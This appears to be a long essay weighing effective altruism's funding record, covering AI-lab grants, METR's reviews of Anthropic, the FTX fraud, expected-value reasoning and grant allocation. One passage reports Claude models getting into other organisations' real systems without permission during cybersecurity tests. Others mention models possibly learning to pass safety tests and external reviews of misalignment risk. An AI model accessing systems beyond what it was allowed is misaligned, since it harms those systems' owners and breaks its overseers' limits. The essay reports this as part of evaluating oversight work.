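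Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization". eNCA reports that Amodei now distances himself from the movement. Torres's description fits the early investors better than the present ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total, so the first two rounds come to about 0.5% of it. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, cites reports that the largest private investors include venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the early money probably mattered more than its share suggests, because Anthropic had only around 40 employees when it closed the second round, and a company that small with little to sell has fewer potential investors.

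Amodei defends building powerful AI with his "race to the top" argument, which holds that a company at the frontier can show that careful practice is possible and so put pressure on its rivals to match it. In October 2026 he argued the point with Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, in an exchange covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage. He said it had kept strict safeguards against biological weapons and had supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

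Calvin's list included $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei agreed that Anthropic had handled some things badly but called the deals and the research spending ordinary business. In saying so he conceded much of the charge, because ordinary business for such a company means making AI more capable as fast as it can. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing to sell shares and found that the company's core plan is for AI to improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Rivals are under at least as much pressure to copy Anthropic's speed as its safeguards.

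### How safety research can make AI more capable

The best example is training on human ratings, which researchers developed partly as a way to make AI safer. It works as follows.

1. A company trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge, but it may answer a question by writing more questions.
2. People compare two of the model's answers to the same request and pick the better one.
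3. A second model learns from those choices to give every answer a score. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.
4. The company trains the first model further, so that it produces answers with high scores.

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Christiano was also advising Open Philanthropy at the time. The method was of interest for safety because people can often recognise what they want even when they can't write it down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than 100 times its size. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same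 method and started the commercial race.

Anthropic counted training models on human preferences as safety work. It said in its second funding announcement that it had released a dataset to help other laboratories do this. A rival could use that dataset to make a model more obedient, which would also make it easier to sell.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that human feedback and several other lines of safety research have failed to align AI but have greatly improved its performance. Human feedback has greatly improved performance, but the claim that it failed to align AI is too strong. Models trained this way follow instructions better and refuse many harmful requests, which is some of what safety researchers wanted. The method's known weakness is that it rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, whether or not they are good.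 Companies also had a strong commercial reason to make their models useful, so they would probably have developed a similar method anyway, though it is unclear how much later.

### What might not exist without the money

Supporters of the grants point to independent groups that now check the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021 and Open Philanthropy helped to fund. A US Senate subcommittee invited METR's president to a hearing on "rogue AI" in September 2026, and METR published his testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The technology news site TNW describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, another non-profit, which investigated a break-in by one of OpenAI's AI agents.

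A case from the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what such groups add. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' real systems without permission. Its staff found three of them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The fourth was in a set that the search had missed, which they came across while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Without METR's involvement, the fourth break-in might have stayed hidden for longer. But all four happened during cybersecurity tests, which exist to measure this kind of danger. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and someone had connected it to the internet by mistake.

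Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher quoted by eNCA, was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI but now thinks that "nobody" would take the issue very seriously without its pioneers. That goes too far, because eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm without needing a grant. More plausibly, the money created the institutions, since few other donors were offering to pay for outside testing of AI models in 2021.

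### What would have happened anyway?

Moskovitz thinks there is effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the $30 million. He thinks it would either have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or received more from its other backers. He hopes that the grant slowed AI down a little, and is "quite skeptical" that it sped anything up. The opposing view is that OpenAI would not have given up a board seat for money it could easily have found elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to their main backers, and that Altman had offered this one in the spirit of an invitation.

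Luck in research complicates his account. Suppose each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of producing the result that wins over large investors. OpenAI says its non-profit raised roughly $135 million in donations, which would have been $105 million without the grant if no other donors had filled the gap. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.99^105, or 65%, with the smaller sum and 74% with the larger one, so the grant would have raised OpenAI's chance of a breakthrough by nine percentage points. If other donors would have filled the gap, the grant didn't change the chance. Everything publicly known about the grant is consistent with both possibilities.

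Even if the two sides agreed on how much faster AI arrived, they would still have to weigh that against whatever Karnofsky achieved on the board. If each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing advanced AI forward by a week raises it by about 0.02 points. Four years of weekly visits would only have had to lower the risk by the same amount to offset this, and no one could detect a change that small in either direction.

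METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether safety work is reducing the danger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against people's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

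If they are right, something other than safety research has kept the danger low so far, and anyone who made the models more capable sooner reduced the margin of safety. This is the best evidence for the critics. It does not show how the same models would have behaved without alignment training, or whether the research will matter more once the models can do serious damage.

METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers cannot check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the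 evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

### Is AI safety neglected, and can money help?

Effective altruists choose causes by three criteria: how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable, meaning how far extra work would help. Written as a sum, the good done by one more dollar is

(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

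The last factor is neglectedness. Another $1 million adds 10% to a field that gets $10 million a year but 0.2% to one that gets $500 million, so the same gift does a fiftieth as much in the larger field if nothing else differs.

Jacobin sets aside the question of whether AI safety is important and argues that it fails effective altruism's other two criteria, neglectedness and tractability. As evidence that the field isn't neglected, it notes that Anthropic, which it calls a leading AI safety organisation, had just gone public at about $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from selling AI. Jacobin also complains that most technical safety research is closely tied to making AI more capable, and if so, very little of the $1.5 trillion counts as spending on safety. Using a public database of grants, Jacobin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on long-term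 risks, mostly AI safety, at nearly $490 million. By comparison, Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power.

Coefficient Giving had argued that AI safety was neglected before the article appeared. Its *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for people to found new AI safety projects, says there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a reason for not leaving those problems to AI companies: "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

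This answer is good for 2026 but may not be in a few years. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff will have about $370 billion to give away. If they gave away 10% a year, or $37 billion, and a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.9 billion a year, nearly four times the 2025 figure. TNW also warns that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with the value of those companies.

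On tractability, Jacobin cites a growing consensus that nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI. People inside the field say much the same. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Tractability, however, depends on whether more work would improve the odds, which it can do long before anyone has a complete solution. Some of the work is also political, and a law like SB 53 does not depend on solving alignment.

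Cotra (2026), who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy for years, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that models may simply have learned to do well on the existing tests. A funder that cannot measure the risk cannot tell whether a grant reduced it. The middle factor in the sum is then unknown, and Coefficient Giving has no better grounds for assuming that it is large than Jacobin has for assuming that it is close to zero. Cotra does report a sign that companies can change course: after the misalignment incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. The incidents may have influenced those decisions more than anything the grants paid for.

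## Does the FTX fraud belong in the record?

Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, went into finance to do good. He was following an idea called earning to give, which holds that someone who takes a highly paid job and donates much of the salary may achieve more than someone who works for a charity. At GiveWell's current figure of $5,500 per life saved with mosquito nets, a trader who gives away $110,000 a year saves about 20 people annually. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, promoted the idea to students. Donors paid for that advice just as they pay for nets, so its worst result, the FTX fraud, belongs in the record along with its best.

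TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* traces the story to 2013, when MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm, and in 2017 he started his own, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. He opened FTX in 2019, and in February 2022 its foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the movement, ran it.

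FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on Alameda's trades, his own investments, political donations and charity. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. McGreevy (2026), in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, reported that an appeals court had upheld the conviction and sentence in June. ABC News, in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), reported that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week.

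### What the fund gave and what came back

By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $34 million was for effective altruism itself, $30 million for work on pandemics and other catastrophes, and $20 million for AI. TIME reported a final total above $160 million, including about $33 million for three organisations connected to MacAskill. The fund never paid some of the money it had promised.

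FTX had said it would give its foundation 1% of its fee revenue. The court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024) reported that the grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's. Lawyers for the bankrupt company listed over 1,200 charitable donations, not all of them from the Future Fund. They contacted more than 300 non-profits that had received over $200 million in total, and by the spring of 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from some 50 of them without going to court. They didn't pursue the smallest recipients, because that would have cost more than it recovered. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a November 2024 post for grant recipients on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the American time limit for new claims had passed, though limits elsewhere may be longer. The recipients have probably kept much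 of the money.

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, announced that the two charities had paid back $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million.

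### Did the movement's advice cause the fraud?

The movement gave Bankman-Fried money and staff as well as advice. Luke Ding, a donor in the movement, invested $6 million in Alameda, and Jaan Tallinn lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency. People who worked at Alameda told TIME that raising a similar sum elsewhere would have taken months, on worse terms. Nearly all its early employees were effective altruists. FTX grew out of Alameda, which would have started later and smaller, if at all, without the movement.

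Effective altruists encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to earn money in order to give it away, but nobody advised him to spend his customers' deposits. Most people who took the same advice presumably went to work and gave money away. The advice helped put him in a position to commit the fraud, which is a much weaker charge than causing it.

The weaker charge still counts in any estimate of what the advice achieved, under Wenar's rule that those who take credit must also take blame. If 80,000 Hours had claimed a tenth of the credit for $200 million of FTX donations, or $20 million, it would also have to record a tenth of the $8 billion shortfall, or $800 million. The $800 million figure overstates its share of the final loss, because the bankruptcy plan approved in 2024 promised most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, plus interest. But customers still waited more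 than two years and missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices.

80,000 Hours interviewed Bankman-Fried on its podcast as a model of an ambitious career. The interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried high risk approach to crypto*, now opens with the notice "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Leaving the interview up with a notice is more honest than deleting it. But an estimate of what earning to give achieves will be too high if it includes the successful donors and drops him as an exception.

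### Did the leaders ignore warnings?

Alameda nearly broke apart within months of its founding. In April 2018 four of its executives confronted Bankman-Fried, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. In their planning document they accused him of misreporting numbers, failing to tell investors about poor results and resisting proper accounting. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused to go, and they left along with about half of its 30 employees.

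According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others told MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about these concerns at the time. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In emails that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the Centre has not explained why. Beckstead nevertheless later ran Bankman-Fried's fund, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, he asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

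The leaders have a partial defence. None of the people who warned them described a crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a reply by a former Alameda employee, notes that staff who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda. Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, and some had lost a fight for control of Alameda. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre. To outsiders, the episode could have looked like an ordinary quarrel at a new company.

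Even so, companies rarely lose half their staff, and the complaints were specific. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that the firm didn't know how much money it had and that Bankman-Fried treated all of it as "one pool". FTX later failed in much the same way. The leaders couldn't have known about the fraud, but they had good reason not to vouch for Bankman-Fried.

Two inquiries followed, but neither settled what the leaders knew about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published that conclusion and few other details, none of them about the leaders' knowledge of his honesty. It said that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and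 waive its legal privileges.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, carried out the second inquiry, which covered only the British charity. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praises the trustees for acting "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, when they set the FTX money aside and took legal advice. It is more critical of the earlier period. Two trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also held positions with FTX's foundation or its fund, so it was not always clear for whom they were acting. Until October 2022 the charity didn't require new trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest. The Commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and both resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is fair, but the Commission did not consider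 whether the 2018 warnings should have kept Bankman-Fried from becoming a major donor.

If the movement's leaders had refused Sam Bankman-Fried's money, FTX would probably have failed anyway. But the movement would have had nothing to repay, and it would not have lent him its reputation.

### Does the reasoning invite such conduct?

In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen he felt strongly that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should be neutral about risk. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earths really did double the total value. When Cowen said that repeated play would end in nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it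 might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022).

The expected value of one play is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, which is 2% better than keeping the one we have. The same calculation applies to every later play, so someone who follows expected value alone never has a reason to stop.

| Plays | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
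|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten plays the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but all of that value comes from a chance of about 1 in 840 of having 1,024 Earths. Anyone who keeps playing is certain to lose everything eventually.

The forum post *Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends the mathematics. It argues that people's intuitions about such bets are terrible, and that there is no paradox for anyone who fully accepts the premise that the prize is worth more than twice the stake. The argument is consistent, but critics doubt the premise. Someone who thinks a second Earth adds less value than the first, or that losing everything is worse than any gain is good, can refuse the bet without making a mistake.

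Defenders of the movement say that most effective altruists would refuse the coin flip. Their best reason is that they don't stake everything on one bet. The Centre for Effective Altruism's example of a 10% chance of saving 100 lives also ignores risk, but a funder who loses that bet has lost one grant and can make others. A gambler with 51% odds who stakes 2% of his money each time will almost certainly come out ahead in the long run, while one who keeps staking all of it will go broke. Karnofsky's 2011 warning against taking expected value estimates literally is another reason to refuse the flip, because nobody can know that the odds are 51%.

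Expected-value reasoning can seem to justify theft. Suppose a trader could take $1 million from well-off customers and give it to charity, where it would do hundreds of times more good. He puts the chance of being caught at 10%. If he is caught, the customers get their money back and the scandal costs his cause L in lost donations. On his figures, the theft is worthwhile if 0.9 × $1 million is more than 0.1 × L, which is true whenever L is below $9 million. But the chance of being caught and the size of L are both guesses made by the person who wants the money. A firm rule against stealing is safer because such calculations are least reliable when the temptation is strongest.

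The movement's writings do warn against this. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX fell, MacAskill wrote that history is full of people who did bad things while believing they were doing good. Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner to celebrate the book. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reports that after the collapse, MacAskill said Bankman-Fried had not embodied the movement's morals. Wenar's essay instead calls him "the perfect prophet of EA".

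How he spent the money suggests that Wenar is mostly wrong about the motive. The non-profits received about $200 million, or 2.5% of the missing $8 billion, which is very little if he was stealing in order to give. In 2018 his colleagues had also accused him of inflating the expected value of his business plans, which is ordinary dishonesty expressed in the movement's terms. But the judge did see a connection. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) quotes Judge Kaplan at the sentencing describing "a man willing to flip a coin" with life on earth, and adding that the funds were not his to use. Bankman-Fried had said openly what risks he would take, and the movement went on treating him as an example to follow. It's fair to blame the movement for that, even though few of its members shared his view of risk.

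### What changed, and what critics say did not

In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, describes the reforms. Both charities have replaced their entire boards, and they now have chief executives, better financial controls, clearer rules on conflicts of interest, and more protection for whistleblowers. They check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and now give more weight to doubts about a donor's character. Robinson thinks the background checks would probably still have missed the FTX fraud, which only expert auditors could have found. Giving more weight to doubts about character might have worked, though, since people had raised such doubts in 2018. Effective Ventures is also breaking itself up so that trouble at one project can't endanger the others. In 2022 some of its projects had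 spent money that FTX had only promised, which Robinson calls a clear mistake.

He does not want a public investigation. He thinks an investigator would learn little new, because the people with private information have no reason to cooperate. He also argues that sceptics would not trust an insider and an outsider would not persuade the movement, but by that reasoning nobody could ever investigate it. The Mintz investigation and related work cost over $750,000, not much less than the independent surveys of the chlorine dispensers, but the public has learned far less from it.

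Critics returned to the subject in late 2026, when Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about the fraud. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, writes that Bankman-Fried used the movement to justify a fraudulent business, and that promising to give away billions doesn't excuse recklessness now. She extends the charge to Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Jacobin reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who was convicted of fraud, despite considerable uproar. The job is administrative, and people who have been punished still need to work, so the hiring alone is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

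Scharpf's complaint is harder to answer because checks on new donors do little to reduce the movement's dependence on a few very large ones. Someone who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. The founders of Anthropic may soon give far more than he did.

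## Is the money spent impartially?

A movement that depends on a few very large donors can still spend their money fairly, but its critics and defenders often mean different things by fairness. Some mean that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it, as in MacAskill's definition. Others mean that a funder does not favour itself or its friends, or that the people affected by a grant have a say in it. A funder can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it could count everyone's benefits equally and send all its money to Malawi without asking any Malawian what they wanted.

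### How Coefficient Giving divided its 2025 grants

By Jacobin's count, Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to reducing long-term and existential risk, mostly from AI, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Jacob Davis argues in the article that the movement spends most of its money sustaining an insular subculture around the tech industry, although its standard example of good giving is still bed nets.

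His figures come from the *EA Grants Database*, an independent website that compiles funders' published grant lists. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dalva asked whether Coefficient Giving publishes an overview of its yearly giving. Another user replied that it did under its old name but now features only selected grants. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* still lists more than 2,200 grants with dates and amounts, so outsiders can check individual grants from the main backer.

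The funder's own totals are in roughly the same proportions. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants to improve the lives of people and farm animals, and the chief executive's letter puts all giving in 2025 above $1 billion. Most of the remaining $600 million or so, about 60% of the total, presumably went to AI and pandemic risks. The $400 million covers much more than Jacobin's $150 million, including chickens, lead poisoning, air pollution, drug research and American housing. Jacobin's lower total may leave out money from other donors, who supplied more than $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed.

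The division has changed since then. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving expected its $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, which implies a total of up to $1.7 billion. In July it raised that sum to $1 billion. This would have lifted GiveWell's share to about 40% if nothing else had changed, but other budgets have grown too, so the real share is probably lower. Coefficient Giving called the increase a "one-off surge" and gave reasons that have little to do with its critics. It expects much more money from Good Ventures and others, and GiveWell's programmes can absorb large sums quickly. It also thinks that advanced AI could make the world so rich that later aid will matter less. The $3.5 billion since promised for 2027 and 2028 suggests that the surge will last longer than "one-off" implied.

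### Can equal weight justify the split?

Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving gives people equal weight in its standard of 1,000, which requires each dollar spent to do 1,000 times as much good as an extra dollar does for someone with an income of $50,000 a year. If doubling a person's income does the same good whoever they are, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000. A programme for people on $500 therefore meets the standard if it adds $10 to their incomes for each dollar spent, while a campaign that helps Americans on $50,000 has to add $1,000.

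The case for spending more than three times as much on long-term risk as on global health comes from longtermism. Its supporters hold that people born centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, and that there could be far more of them. On this view, a funder who ignores future people is partial in the same way as one who ignores foreigners.

At $5,500 a life, $490 million spent on nets would save about 89,000 people. To match that, the grants for long-term risk would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people now alive by 89,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 90,000. If the catastrophe would also prevent 100 billion future lives, a reduction of about 1 in a million would be enough. Longtermism makes these grants easier to justify, but a funder who cares only about people now alive could accept the same split if it thought a year's grants cut the risk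 by more than 1 in 90,000.

Critics can reasonably doubt the argument on two grounds. First, nobody can measure whether a year of grants lowers the risk by 1 in 90,000, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by speeding up AI. Second, MacAskill's formal statement of impartiality compares worlds that contain the same people, so it does not settle whether someone who never comes into existence has lost anything. Much of the longtermist calculation depends on the answer. A person can count everyone equally and still think that preventing a death matters more than making a future birth possible.

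In the letter, Berger writes that Coefficient Giving tries to equalise the good done by an extra dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", but that it still has to make budget decisions between rival outlooks. The funder calls its approach worldview diversification, which means funding work based on several views of what matters most instead of only one. Berger counts diversification as an extra reason to fund GiveWell, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for it. A few people therefore use their judgement to split one couple's fortune between AI and global health. Their split is compatible with equal weight, but other splits would be too.

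### Grants close to home

Giving everyone's interests equal weight cannot explain why a funder would pay for a country house. In 2022 Effective Ventures used money from Open Philanthropy to buy Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. It planned to hold conferences and workshops there. Supporters argued that owning a venue could be cheaper over time than renting one, and that the charity could always sell it. Effective Ventures announced in 2024 that it would sell the house.

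The resale value makes the purchase less extravagant than it looks. £15 million was then about $19 million, enough to save roughly 3,500 lives through nets at GiveWell's current figure. But if the charity recovered the full price after two years, and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on the money, the purchase cost about $1.9 million plus upkeep. That $1.9 million would save about 350 lives. Any loss on the sale would add to the cost. The organisers may have thought the sum reasonable, but they and their colleagues would also use the house.

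Personal ties were closer still in the $30 million OpenAI grant of 2017. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it published the grant, which many foundations don't do, so readers could take them into account. But disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. If an outside panel had assessed the grant, Open Philanthropy would have had a much better answer to the suspicion that it had paid its friends.

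GiveWell says that for most of 2013 it did not disclose a social relationship between its staff and the staff of a charity it recommended. It lists this among its smaller mistakes and says the tie was neither family nor financial.

More recently, Berger disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in December 2025. He did not explain who now decides on grants to the programme. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, then a side project by students at Stanford. The first full cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 at a time, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety.

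Many of the grants for students and newcomers are small. Good Ventures lists $244,728 for a fellowship on existential risk at the University of Chicago and $18,309 for office access for an Oxford AI safety group. Open Philanthropy lists $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina and $1.6 million for the London Initiative for Safe AI, and it paid Princeton $27,555 to develop a course on existential risk. These five grants total about $2 million, while the Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals, received $10 million in a single grant in January 2025.

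Total spending on building up the field is much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. According to Berger's letter, technical research received $46 million that year, which suggests that about $120 million went to the other two. Funding for technical research then rose to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

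In a young field, almost everyone qualified to do the work will know the people who fund it, so acquaintance alone is weak evidence of favouritism. Better evidence is that Coefficient Giving rates its own grants far more highly than GiveWell does, as the two organisations found when they compared their assessments. Some of that gap reflects GiveWell's general scepticism about risky projects. Outside reviewers could separate favouritism from that scepticism by scoring applications without knowing who had applied. This would be harder where reviewers can guess the author from the research plan, but a student group's request for office space should be easy to anonymise.

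### Does recruiting donors pay for itself?

Defenders of spending on the movement say it multiplies giving. If $1 spent on recruiting donors brings $10 to good charities, a funder who cares only about the poor should fund recruiting first. The movement has found donors. Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to charity, passed 10,000 pledges in 2025, from 116 countries. Doneer Effectief, a Dutch group, raised over $9 million that year. By Coefficient Giving's own count, the groups it supports to recruit donors moved about $300 million in 2025.

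Those are totals, and the multiplier also depends on what the donors would have done otherwise:

(money raised × share that good charities would not have received anyway) ÷ cost of raising it

Suppose a group spends $1 million and raises $9 million. If the donors would have given a third of that to equally good charities anyway, the group has added $6 million, or $6 for each dollar spent. If they would have given eight-ninths of it anyway, the group has added only $1 million, and the funder could have done as much good by spending its money on bed nets. The funder should count donations to the movement's own groups separately, because otherwise the same dollar can be counted as a success twice before it reaches anyone outside the movement.

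The best-known estimate comes from Giving What We Can itself, which calculated that each dollar it spent from 2020 to 2022 brought effective charities about $30, or $9 on a conservative estimate. The calculation relied partly on members' own accounts of what they would have given otherwise, which people are bad at judging. Members who have just made a public promise also have a reason to credit it for their giving. But even if the $30 figure were five times too high, each dollar spent would still have brought in $6.

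A randomised trial could better measure how much a pledge increases donations. A charity could invite a random half of its mailing list to take the pledge, then compare both halves' donations for several years. Without a trial, comparing forecasts with results is a useful check, and GiveWell's forecasts have been too optimistic. In April 2023 it expected to raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than its largest funder, but it raised $307 million. Averages can also hide weak organisations. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) counts over 70 organisations in the field, most with fewer than five full-time staff, and each has to cover its fixed costs before it adds anything.

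The multiplier cannot justify AI safety fellowships, because these recruit workers. The value of a fellowship depends on what its graduates achieve and whether they would have entered the field anyway. An 80% employment rate among people chosen from the top 4% to 7% of applicants does not establish either.

### What people in Kenya and Ghana said about lives and income

GiveWell has to weigh preventing a death against raising a poor family's income, and for years its staff set the weights. In 2019 it paid IDinsight to ask people similar to the recipients how they would weigh the two. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews with about 1,820 people in extreme poverty. They lived in two counties in Kenya and two districts in Ghana and spent an average of $329 a year, according to *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and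 colleagues, 2024). Community leaders ranked households by wealth, interviewers checked the ranking with a short questionnaire, and 94% of the people they approached completed the survey.

In one of IDinsight's two main methods, interviewers described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years and a vaccine that would cut this to 15. They asked how much people would pay for the vaccine, in instalments, for themselves or their child. The average for a child under five was $204. Since the vaccine removes a risk of 5 in 1,000, the implied value of one child's life is $204 ÷ 0.005, or about $40,800.

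In the other, people chose between programmes for their community. One might save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while the alternative would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. Interviewers then changed the numbers to find when people switched.

IDinsight converted the answers into GiveWell's unit, in which doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Its published figures equal the dollar values divided by about $286, roughly what a very poor person spends in a year.

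| Source of the weight | Averting the death of a child under five | Averting the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: paying for a vaccine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |

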